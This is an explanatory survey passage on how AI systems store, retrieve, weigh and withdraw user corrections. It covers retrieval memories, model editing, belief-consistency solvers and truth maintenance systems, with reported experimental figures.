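To find out why feedback sometimes failed to help, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that TeachMe gave after teaching. In 54%, the right fact was in memory but the search did not return it. In 24%, the fact was missing from memory. In 12%, the model had the fact but reasoned badly, and in the remaining 10%, it built a good proof but scored another one higher.

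When asked which of four animals is warm-blooded, TeachMe chose the toad instead of the skunk. The memory contained the sentence "A mammal is warm-blooded", but the search missed it. In a separate measurement, the search placed the right fact among its top five results only 51.0% of the time, and among its top ten 58.8% of the time. A longer list also includes more irrelevant sentences that can mislead the model.

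A question from the trial with real users, about what uses gills to breathe water, shows how that happens. TeachMe originally chose salmon, the right answer, but a bad proof for penguins scored almost as high. After teaching, the search returned the user's sentence "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate." The sentence is true but has nothing to do with gills. Adding it above the question shifted the scores slightly, and TeachMe switched to penguins. The same sentence had supplied the fact TeachMe needed for a question about how birds find locations.

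To prevent this error, the search needed a way to return nothing when nothing in memory was relevant. Checking whether a correction is true would not have helped. A user in the trial took only about 13 teaching actions, so a search that fetches up to five sentences from such a small memory will probably often return some irrelevant ones.

These results come from a 2022 model, memories of at most about 2,000 sentences, and one user at a time. A modern search method, which compares meanings instead of words, should find the sentence about the skunk more often. But a deployed memory could be far larger, with many more similar sentences that the search could retrieve by mistake.

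### Storing what the user meant

TeachMe relies on its user knowing the right answer, which suits a teacher but not someone who is asking because they don't know. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having users correct the model's understanding of the question.

When a user asked GPT-3 for a word similar to "good", it answered "wood" because it interpreted "similar" as similar in sound. MemPrompt makes the model state its interpretation along with its answer, in this case "The homophone of good is". A user who wanted a synonym can then see the misunderstanding without knowing any synonyms. The user replies that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and MemPrompt stores that clarification with the original question. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", MemPrompt retrieves the clarification and adds it to the new question, and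 the model answers "amazed".

On questions about relations between words, such as synonyms and homophones, the share of tasks GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%, and its answers were almost always right when it did so. The gains were smaller on questions about whether an action was acceptable. Accuracy on these rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when the clarifications named a moral category, such as loyalty or harm, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when they were written as free text. A simulated user supplied all the feedback.

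The score on words was probably near-perfect because few misunderstandings were possible. The task had only five relations, and GPT-3 could already produce many synonyms, so a handful of clarifications covered almost all of them. A false premise about honey is harder to correct because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Clarifications are also safer to accept, since people are seldom wrong about what they meant. But a clarification may hold for only one person. For example, a songwriter who asks for a similar word may well want a rhyme. Madaan and colleagues tested one user at a time and assumed that nobody would give hostile feedback, though they did not expect this to hold in real use.

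MemPrompt also stores each clarification under the question that prompted it, and looks for an earlier question that resembles the new one, while TeachMe looks for a fact that does. Searching the clarifications themselves would find nothing in a case like "What is akin to pretty?", because the clarification "I wanted a synonym" shares no words with the question. For facts, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues found that searching by the original question was worse, returning the right fact in the top five only 36.6% of the time. MemPrompt also ignores any match below a minimum similarity, which is the kind of filter that was needed for the gills question.

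### Repairing the answer afterwards

A system can also apply the correction to the model's output instead of its input. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, did this for a model that writes plans for everyday tasks. In one plan for seeing an alligator, driving to the zoo and getting in the car could come in either order. A user commented, "Get in a car before driving". A second model, the *corrector*, translated this general remark into a specific edit that put getting in the car first. The system also stored the remark so it could repair similar plans later.

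When given the right remark, the corrector produced exactly the expected edit for 38% of faulty plans, compared with 3.5% for a version that received no feedback. Exact matching is a strict test, and in about a third of the sampled failures, the edit was correct but differed from the expected one. When the corrector received a remark about some other plan, it scored 3%, about the same as with no feedback, so an irrelevant remark seems to have been more useless than harmful.

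The evidence that stored remarks help with new plans is much weaker. On a set of 72 plans, each a variation on one the system had seen, the number repaired exactly rose from 5 (6.9%) to 12 (16.7%).

The approach is attractive for plans, code and other structured output, where a user can see an edit before accepting it. It fits factual questions less well, because changing the final answer from "yes" to "no" leaves the false premise in place and the new answer without a reason to support it. The corrector also needed 843 training examples for this one task.

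### Deciding whether a correction applies

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, made relevance a separate decision. Their system, SERAC, keeps corrections in a memory and trains a *scope classifier* to estimate whether a given correction should affect a given question. (They use "scope" only for the questions a correction should affect, not for its users or period.) If the most relevant correction scores at least 0.5, a second small model answers the question as if the correction were true. Otherwise the original model answers as though the memory didn't exist:

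$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the question, *z\** the most relevant correction, *g* the classifier, *h* the second model and *f*<sub>base</sub> the original one. In the gills example, a working classifier would have given the sentence about magnetic patterns a low score, and the system would have kept its original answer, salmon.

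Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten corrections at once, on questions that either followed from a correction or closely resembled one without being affected by it. SERAC gave the corrected answer 91.3% of the time when it should have, and changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. The best of the other methods gave the corrected answer only 51.5% of the time when it should have. On an easier test, SERAC still worked well with 75 corrections at once, while the two learned weight editors in the comparison failed almost completely.

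Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier. It recognised 85.5% of the harder questions that a correction should affect, while the second model answered 98.7% of such questions correctly when given the right correction. In TeachMe, too, finding the fact was a bigger problem than reasoning from it. On a fact-checking task, SERAC's classifier correctly dismissed only 70.6% of the claims that most closely resembled a correction but should not be affected by it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the task is hard partly because its claims can differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths from coronavirus. The correction about honey raises the same problem, because a question about a baby and one about a six-year-old may differ only in the child's age.

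Later research has had trouble measuring this skill. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) took 1,689 questions from three standard datasets and tried reciting the stored correction, reasoning from it, and ignoring the memory on each one. Ignoring the memory was never the only option that worked, because every question asked about something a correction had changed. A system that always used its memory would have looked perfect on these tests, and they could not have exposed the gills error. When Singh removed the relevant correction for half of a sample, choosing well between the options added 4.2 percentage points.

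### Writing the correction into the weights

If search is the weak point, it is tempting to dispense with it. A correction in the weights needs no search and takes up no room in the model's input. The most popular way to make such an edit relies on the finding that some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A pattern of activations representing a subject, such as honey, goes in as a *key*, and a pattern that leads to some fact about it comes out as a *value*. *MEMIT*, a widely used editing method, looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights *W*<sub>0</sub> that makes this sum as small as possible:

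$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the new keys produce the new values, and the second is small when the old keys still produce the old ones. The two λs set the balance between these terms. The same weights produce both the old and new values, so an edit will usually disturb some existing knowledge.

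Published success rates for such methods used to be close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this came from lenient testing. One of its questions asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test gave the model each correct word of the answer before asking for the next one, so a model that got "Horacio" wrong could still earn credit for "Coppola". It also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed. When edited models answered normally, average success after a single correction was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual test. After 1,000 successive corrections, it was about 10%.

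Newer methods still work after many more edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, broke down after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, although applying 10,000 edits in a single batch still worked. They attribute the breakdown to the way the changes add up. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits if the method doesn't account for earlier ones, and more slowly if it does. They derived a one-at-a-time update that gives the same result as the batch and keeps the growth within a fixed limit.

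With their method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to questions in their original wording 91.3% of the time after 10,000 edits, and its scores on general tests hardly fell. Success fell to 49.0% on rephrased questions, and real users will rarely repeat a question word for word. The model also kept its original answer to unrelated questions only 8.8% of the time. That figure was already 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so part of the problem may be a very strict test, but the result is still a concern. Results were better on a second dataset, at 84.5% for rephrased questions and 37.2% for unrelated ones.

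Other work has tested more edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the loss of general ability to damage in a few dominant directions of the weight matrices, and protected those directions through as many as 20,000 edits. However, the number of edits a model can tolerate depends heavily on the test. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), one method's score on following instructions about the edited facts was 67.3% after 20 edits to Llama-3.1-8B and 59.2% after 40.

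A user who corrects a premise also expects the system to draw the obvious conclusions from it. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this with two-step questions. For example, a model trained on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan should be able to name her country's head of state. The edited models recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time, but after ordinary fine-tuning they answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. They often repeated the new fact instead, giving "Japan" as the head of state.

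Shi's explanation is that the model works out the second step in its middle layers, while fine-tuning mostly changes what happens near the output. The model learns to say "Japan", but its middle layers still represent the woman's old country. Shi therefore added a training term that makes the phrase "her country of citizenship" produce nearly the same internal state as the word "Japan". Success on two-step questions rose to 62–71%, compared with 51–54% for the unedited models on the same chains with facts they had always known.

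This is a considerable improvement, but in the main experiments Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each test case, so the result does not show that thousands of corrections could share one model. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model can write "She is a citizen of Japan" and then work from its own text, which should make the problem less severe. The edits still changed the model's answers about other facts. Of the questions about neighbouring facts, such as other people's citizenship, that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly before editing, it got only 66% right after Shi's edits and 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

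Singh compared several methods on RippleEdits, which tests both whether the consequences of a correction follow and whether other facts about the same subject survive. Each score is the share of questions the model answered correctly:

| How the model received the correction | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| As text in its input | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| INLAY (stored answer, boosted at output) | 22.5% | 28.7% |
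| AlphaEdit (weights) | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| ROME (weights) | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| No correction | 7.4% | 15.2% |

INLAY is Singh's own system. It keeps the model frozen and raises the probability of the stored answer's words, which works well for the corrected question but gives the model nothing to reason from. Putting the correction in the input as plain text ranked first on both models, and on Qwen2.5-7B the two weight editors did little or no better than making no correction. The comparison covers only 100 edits, but *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found the same ranking with a far larger set of real factual updates. There, retrieval beat the specialised editing methods by a wide margin but needed more computation per question.

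Mitchell and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2022. When they gave the original model a retrieved correction as text, it answered only 27.8% of the harder questions correctly. They trained a second model partly because language models of the time often failed to use retrieved text. Newer models use their input much better, so the simplest part of TeachMe's design remains a good choice. Text entries are also easier to inspect and delete than edits to weights.

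A text memory therefore looks like the better default for users' corrections. Weight editing makes more sense for a limited set of settled facts that many people ask about, where saving computation on every question matters. Even then, its poor performance on rephrased questions is a serious drawback.

### Memory controls in current assistants

The large commercial assistants also store memories as text, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give users some control over them. The controls resemble TeachMe's, but in TeachMe the user wrote or approved nearly every sentence. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about the study's participants and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a detectable request, though the study may have missed indirect requests because it identified requests by their wording. Even so, a user who opens the memory page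 is mostly checking notes that the assistant wrote about them.

This is a lot of work for users, who have to notice each bad memory and repair it individually, as *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out. Many don't know what to look for. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that it lasted only as long as one chat window and would start a new chat to clear a misunderstanding, so they would have no reason to look for a stored error. Others thought that their conversations went straight into the model's training, so they may assume that deleting an error is pointless. Participants wanted to review, edit and delete memories, and to see how the assistant was using them.

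An accurate memory can also cause problems when the system uses it at the wrong moment. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant reported problems with memory "every three or four days". In one role-play, a companion interrupted a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a fear of thunder that it remembered. As in the gills error, the stored fact was true, but the system should not have used it there. Deleting the entry would be a mistake, because the user may want comfort during a real storm.

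To correct such errors, users need to know which memory affected which answer. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends linking each response to the memories behind it and separating what a user said from what the system inferred. TeachMe's interface did some of this in 2022. It listed the retrieved sentences above each answer and put a "forget it!" link next to every sentence in its memory.

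## Reconciling a correction with the system's other beliefs

A correction changes one sentence, but the system may hold many others that conflict with it. Suppose the honey parent's system approved raw milk and honeyed porridge for the baby because it held the premise "Natural foods are safe for babies." The parent then marks that premise as false. Both approvals are still in the system's records, and it should drop them. But it shouldn't drop everything it inferred from the premise, because it may also have approved mashed banana, which is safe.

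Language models contradict themselves even before anyone corrects them, because they answer each question separately. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. A correction memory like TeachMe's doesn't solve this, because it never compares its stored sentences with each other or with the system's past answers.

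A *belief bank* stores the system's own answers, each with a confidence score, so that a program can find answers that cannot all be true and revise some of them.

### How BeliefBank finds and settles a conflict

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) adds such a store to a frozen version of the question-answering model Macaw. Each belief consists of a sentence, a truth value, and a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence. For example, the store might mark "a poodle is a dog" as true with weight 0.9. Rules connect the sentences and have their own weights, so "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have weight 0.8. A pair of rules can state that nothing is both a bird and a fish. People selected and checked the rules, so the rules may contain information that the model lacks.

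A rule applies when the system believes its condition, and the system breaks the rule if it also rejects the conclusion. The measure of inconsistency is the share of applicable rules that the system breaks:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of rules broken}}{\text{number of rules that apply}}$$

If 40 rules apply and the system breaks 10, τ is 0.25 and its consistency, 1 − τ, is 75%. This score does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. A system that rejected every sentence would break no rule of the form "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", because it would never accept that X is a dog. Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules that run backward, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or…", to discourage the system from rejecting everything.

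To settle conflicts, BeliefBank uses a *weighted MaxSAT solver*. This is a standard program that takes a set of weighted statements, which may not all be able to hold together, and finds the truth values that break the least total weight. BeliefBank treats the model's own answers as statements of this kind, so changing an answer has a cost, just as breaking a rule does:

$$\text{total cost} = \lambda \sum_{\text{answers changed}} w_i \; + \sum_{\text{rules broken}} w_j$$

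The number λ sets how much weight the model's confidence gets relative to the rules. The researchers tuned it, along with the rule weights, on a separate set of 1,072 facts.

BeliefBank also feeds its beliefs back to the model to influence later answers, whereas the solver revises answers the model has already given. It places three stored beliefs about the same subject above each new question. Macaw originally said that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when "a swallow is not a fish" appeared above the question. A more careful version of BeliefBank picks the beliefs that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no".

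### When a user says that a pine is a vertebrate

In one BeliefBank experiment, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. The solver rejected the second answer because rejecting the first would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree. The same comparison of conflicts can determine whether the system accepts or rejects a false claim from a user.

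Suppose the system believes "a pine is a plant" with weight 0.9 and "a pine is a tree" with weight 0.8. Its rule that trees are plants has weight 0.8, and its rule that no plant is a vertebrate is hard, meaning the solver may never break it. A user now asserts "a pine is a vertebrate" with weight *w*. These weights are invented, and λ is 1.

| What the solver could conclude about the pine | What that overrides | Cost |
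|---|---|---|
| Plant, tree, not a vertebrate | The user's claim | *w* |
| Vertebrate and tree, not a plant | The plant belief (0.9) and the rule about trees (0.8) | 1.7 |
| Vertebrate, neither plant nor tree | The plant belief (0.9) and the tree belief (0.8) | 1.7 |
| Vertebrate and plant | The hard rule | Not allowed |

If *w* is below 1.7, the lowest-penalty choice is to refuse the claim. If *w* is above 1.7, the solver accepts it and concludes that a pine is not a plant. The false claim has to outweigh the combined weight of the belief it contradicts and the support for that belief, so a true belief connected to others that support it is harder to overturn than an isolated one.

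Unfortunately, this protects errors just as well. Suppose the system believes "a whale is a fish" (0.9) and "a whale has gills" (0.8), with a rule that animals with gills are fish (0.8) and a hard rule that no fish is a mammal. A user correctly says that a whale is a mammal. To accept this, the system must give up the fish belief and either the belief about gills or the gill rule, again a total weight of 1.7. The solver refuses the correction unless its weight is above 1.7, because it has only the weights to go on, and these are the same whichever of the two users is right.

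The user can get around this by correcting the supporting belief first. Suppose each of the user's statements has weight 0.95. "A whale does not have gills" outweighs the opposite belief, which has weight 0.8. If the user then says that a whale is a mammal, accepting both statements means giving up the two old beliefs, which have a total weight of 1.7. Accepting only the statement about gills means giving up the old gills belief and the user's second statement, which have a total weight of 1.75. The solver therefore accepts both. This is a good reason to show users the premises that support a premise, as TeachMe does when it tries a question again. But someone could plant the claim about pines the same way, by first denying that a pine is a tree.

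In BeliefBank, the maximum weight is 1, so a single claim entered as an ordinary belief could never reach 1.7. When the researchers had a person correct the system, they forced the corrections through, effectively giving them infinite weight. This works when the corrector is trusted, but it would also let the claim about pines through. Much therefore depends on how the designer sets a user's weight, which the next section covers.

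### What BeliefBank gained and where it failed

The test covered 85 animals and plants, with 12,525 facts about them and 2,612 rules. The researchers asked questions in ten batches and ran the solver after each one. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts.

| System | F1 after all ten batches | Consistency |
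|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With feedback of relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0% |

Most of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about which statements exclude each other are well suited to removing such errors. A current model would make far fewer of them, so the same rules would probably improve it much less.

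The test also favoured the solver. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and inferred the rest by applying the rules, so the answer key largely agreed with the rules, and a solver that enforces them will move answers toward that key. The gain is still real, because the rules exclude actual errors, such as calling a poodle a bathroom. But rules that fit the world less closely than these fitted the test would probably improve accuracy by less than 17 points.

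In a brief trial with a human corrector, a person corrected all the bad beliefs after the first batch, an average of six, and the system then continued with the solver as before. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond what the corrected beliefs contributed, so the corrections improved other answers. Kassner and colleagues don't explain what the average was taken over. The first batch contained about 1,250 answers, and at the accuracy they report it must have had far more than six errors, so it is hard to say how many corrections the two-point gains required. They also didn't test a false correction, which would presumably have spread its effects by the same route if forced through.

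The solver sometimes replaced a correct belief with a false one. For example, Macaw correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The system believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules treated such features as signs of a cat. Together, these rules outweighed both the original belief and a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. Li, Wang and Mudel's *MemoryBank*, a student project that tried to do without the handmade rules, gives BeliefBank's rule weights as 0.7 or 0.3. If the weak rules had weight 0.3, six of them would add up to 1.8, more than the 1.6 total of a belief of 0.9 and a rule of 0.7.

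The underlying problem is that the solver adds up the weights as if each rule were separate evidence. Having a tail and catching mice are both poor reasons to call a rat a cat, and many poor reasons shouldn't make the conclusion nearly certain. User statements could add up in the same way. Ten people who repeat one misconception may all have learned it from the same website, but if the system enters their statements separately, the solver counts the misconception as ten separate pieces of evidence.

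Feedback had a different weakness, in that it depended on the order of the questions. After the system wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, it placed that answer above a later question, and Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. The researchers also asked every question again with relevant answers from the uncorrected model as context. F1 reached only 74.5, compared with 77.8 when the system fed back randomly chosen beliefs about the same subject as it went along. Old answers seem to help more when the system can improve them first.

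### Getting the rules from a model

BeliefBank's rules covered a small set of animals and plants, and nobody could write enough of them by hand for a general assistant. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which uses a second model to estimate the rules. This model does *natural language inference*, which means it takes two sentences and predicts whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

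ConCoRD gives each combination of answers a score and chooses the highest. In simplified form, the score is

$$\phi = \prod_{\text{answers kept}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \times \prod_{\text{relations broken}} (1-r_j)$$

where *p* is the answering model's probability for an answer and *r* is the second model's confidence in a relation. Suppose the answering model says that a sparrow is a bird (0.95) but has no feet (0.70), and the second model is 90% sure that being a bird implies having feet. Keeping both answers scores 19 × 2.33 × 0.1, or about 4.4. Changing only the answer about feet scores 19, and changing only the answer about being a bird scores 2.33. ConCoRD therefore concludes that sparrows have feet. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a MaxSAT solver can do the search here too.

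On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 for one version of Macaw and from 0.855 to 0.931 for a larger one. These starting scores are much higher than the 0.693 in the earlier work, so the two systems' final scores aren't comparable. It is fairer to compare ConCoRD with a version of itself that used the handmade rules instead of estimated ones, which scored 0.862 and 0.905. The estimated rules did better, perhaps because the second model didn't have to apply a general rule where it didn't fit.

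This approach depends heavily on the second model. MemoryBank, an earlier attempt, gained only about six points in accuracy over its baseline and fell short of BeliefBank. Li and colleagues found that their inference models judged many valid rules to be "neutral" because the models lacked the necessary knowledge. One model also mishandled the word "not", judging with 88% confidence that "An owl can fly" contradicts "A human is not a company".

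One of the ConCoRD experiments comes close to a user correction. The researchers took a sentence from a source document, fixed it as true, and let ConCoRD choose again among the answering model's top four answers. Asked for Australia's first capital, the model had answered Canberra. Given a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital, ConCoRD switched the answer to Melbourne. But the gains across 2,713 questions were small. For the largest model, word overlap with the right answer rose from 0.332 to 0.351, while always picking the best of the four answers would have scored 0.423. Some changes made the answer worse, even though the added sentence came from a document known to contain the right one. ConCoRD also had no way to reject the sentence, so it would have treated a false one as true.

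In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) went further with REFLEX, which uses a single model, Entailer, to supply both the beliefs and the rules. Here Entailer writes premises for every answer option, then premises for those premises, and so on. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, and Entailer scores all the statements and inferences as before. The resulting *belief graph* has more than 350 statements per question on average. A MaxSAT solver then reconciles the statements by finding the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, and REFLEX discards any inference that still conflicts with the result.

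One question was about what happens when ice is heated. The model rejected the right answer, that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it believed that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two facts together imply the rejected answer. The solver changed that answer to true.

REFLEX made the beliefs much more consistent without making the answers more accurate:

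| Test | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

This is probably because REFLEX gets no outside information. BeliefBank's rules came from people and ConCoRD's from a model with different training, so both could catch errors that the answering model would miss. REFLEX can only compare the model's beliefs with each other, and if several are wrong in the same direction, the solver will change the answer to match them. For example, the model strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the statement that river deltas always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that answer to true. The whale example works the same way, except that no user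 was involved in the river delta case.

In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to fix, another 30% involved a missing rule, and about 10% involved a bad rule. In one case with a bad rule, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

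A user could help with the false beliefs, since a correction adds outside information. But REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so the correction would be lost at the next question. The researchers list both a persistent graph and a way for people to correct its least certain parts as future work.

Another option is to teach the rules to the model. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this with the BeliefBank rules and reports better accuracy and consistency than ConCoRD, and the model needs no solver when it answers. But the rules are then part of the weights, which makes a bad rule hard to find and remove.

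### Checking answers from newer models

These systems date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly used models that are very weak by current standards. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They wrote 390 "case files" on subjects such as scheduling and access control, each with several related questions in which the model had to classify a statement as following from the file, contradicting it, or undetermined.

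Their system has the model translate each new answer into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is compatible with the file and the earlier answers. If it isn't, the solver returns a small set of answers that cannot all be true. The system shows this set to the model and prompts it for a revision. After two failed attempts, the system changes the newest answer to "unknown".

| How DeepSeek-R1 answered | Accuracy | Sets of answers with no contradiction | Time relative to direct answers |
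|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| With a chain of thought | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| By majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| With the solver's check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

A model can therefore get more answers right and still contradict itself almost as often. Thinking longer barely made the model more consistent, but the solver helped a great deal. The results were similar for the other four models in the full comparison. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a second table gives different starting values for the same model, 68% accuracy and 62% consistent sets. The translation into logic was also wrong in about 7% of 100 sampled cases.

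The test resembles REFLEX more than BeliefBank because the case file was always correct and no user tried to change it. As it stands, the repair rule would work poorly for corrections. It chooses the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, so it tries to change the newest statement first. A user's correction is nearly always the newest statement, and if it is true, the older answers are the ones that need to change. Salla and colleagues found that letting the system withdraw earlier answers raised the share of consistent sets only from 89% to 91%, but with their case files it rarely needed to withdraw any. That option would probably matter much more with corrections.

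### Withdrawing a correction and its consequences

The system may need to withdraw a correction it has accepted, because the user made a mistake, the facts changed, or someone planted a falsehood. Withdrawing a statement is different from asserting its opposite. If the system withdraws "pasteurised honey is safe from birth", it should return to what it would have believed without that statement. It might or might not then believe that honey is unsafe.

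BeliefBank makes part of undoing a bad correction easy because it reruns the solver on the model's raw answers. Suppose a user got "a pine is a vertebrate" accepted with a weight of 2, and the solver changed "a pine is a plant" to false. If the designer deletes the claim and reruns the solver, the belief that a pine is a plant comes back with a weight of 0.9. Feedback complicates this because the false claim may have influenced the raw answers too. If the claim was in the model's input when the system asked whether a pine has a spine, rerunning the solver won't fix that answer, so the system has to identify which questions to ask again.

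Computer scientists worked out a general solution in the 1970s and 1980s. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace it to Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979. Such a system records a *justification* for each conclusion, which is a set of beliefs that together support it. It keeps a conclusion as long as at least one justification is intact:

$$\text{keep}(b) \iff \text{for some justification } J \text{ of } b, \text{ the system keeps every belief in } J$$

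The chain of justifications ends in assumptions, such as a user's statement, that the system holds without further support. For example, a user might state that "pasteurised honey is safe from birth". The system might infer that a certain biscuit is safe for the baby and put it in Tuesday's meal plan. It might also infer that porridge with honey is safe, and therefore that plain porridge is safe, which the child's doctor has also said. When the user withdraws the statement about honey, the belief that the biscuit is safe loses its only justification, and so does the meal plan. The system still believes that plain porridge is safe because the doctor's advice supports it.

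Johan de Kleer's *assumption-based* version, published in 1986, stores with each belief every set of assumptions sufficient to support it. For the porridge, these sets are {honey statement} and {doctor's advice}. The system can then immediately identify which beliefs would still have support without the honey statement, and can compare several possibilities side by side. But the number of sets can grow very quickly.

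Current models don't do this reliably if a user simply tells them that a premise no longer holds. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. After the model chose candidate B, who had priority, the researchers withdrew that priority. In half the cases B also had the highest score, so B was still the correct answer.

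All the models chose correctly at first. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed. They seem to have treated the withdrawal of a reason for an answer as a reason against it. When they wrote a short explanation first, they kept the right answer 74.5% of the time. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. Larger models may well do better, but a system built on models like these would drop beliefs that still have support along with those that have lost it. Recorded justifications avoid this because the system can check whether a belief has any support left.

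*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the records can matter. It studies an agent that remembers which software packages, datasets and other items have passed a check, so that it can publish them without checking again. In one case, a library depended on a model signed with a key, and someone later revoked the key. The revocation notice named only the key. The agent's memory still contained the true statement that the library had passed, and the agent published the library.

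With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The rate rose from 55% for direct dependents to 71% for items at least three steps away. The Tether system stores each result with a list of the items it depends on. Before the agent reads a result, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole memory and shows the result as unsettled if it finds a failure. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the unsafe items and used 37% fewer checks than if it had checked everything each time. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

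Tether never stores the "unsettled" mark. It recomputes a result's status at each reading, so the result can become valid again if its support is restored. When the researchers stored the marks, unsafe publication rose to 2.0%, because the model later treated some of them as reported facts. Recomputing the status is a useful precaution for user corrections too, since a user may withdraw a statement and later turn out to have been right.

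But the records must be complete. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. When the dependency and the request came in separate sessions, the agent published 9.4% or 22.1% of the unsafe items, depending on which came first. It published 1 of 370 unsafe items when all the links were in place, but 40 of 81 when one was missing. Ordinary conversation is probably more like the separate sessions, because people rarely explain what a statement depends on when they make it.

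PACMI applies truth maintenance to an assistant's notes about a user. If the user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, it marks the old address as superseded. It marks notes that depended on that address, such as restaurant suggestions, as needing verification or as history. It deletes nothing, so the assistant can still say where the user used to live. In the tests, PACMI answered all questions about the past correctly, while a system that had a model rewrite old notes answered 42% correctly.

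The benefit of following the links was less clear. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case involved only six old notes, and the model usually had the new information anyway, so outdated notes had little opportunity to cause errors. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test left out what was apparently the hardest part for Tether.

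When a belief is corrected, the system may also have to deal with actions the agent took because of it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that handles both beliefs and actions. When someone revokes a belief, MemTX also revokes the beliefs derived from it and sets aside summaries so that the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources. If the agent has acted on the belief, MemTX logs a compensating step when the action is reversible. When it is irreversible, as with some refunds, MemTX can only record the damage. The researchers checked 5.5 million possible states of the system and found none in which a recorded dependent escaped this process. But they acknowledge that a conclusion can't be repaired if the system never recorded its origin.

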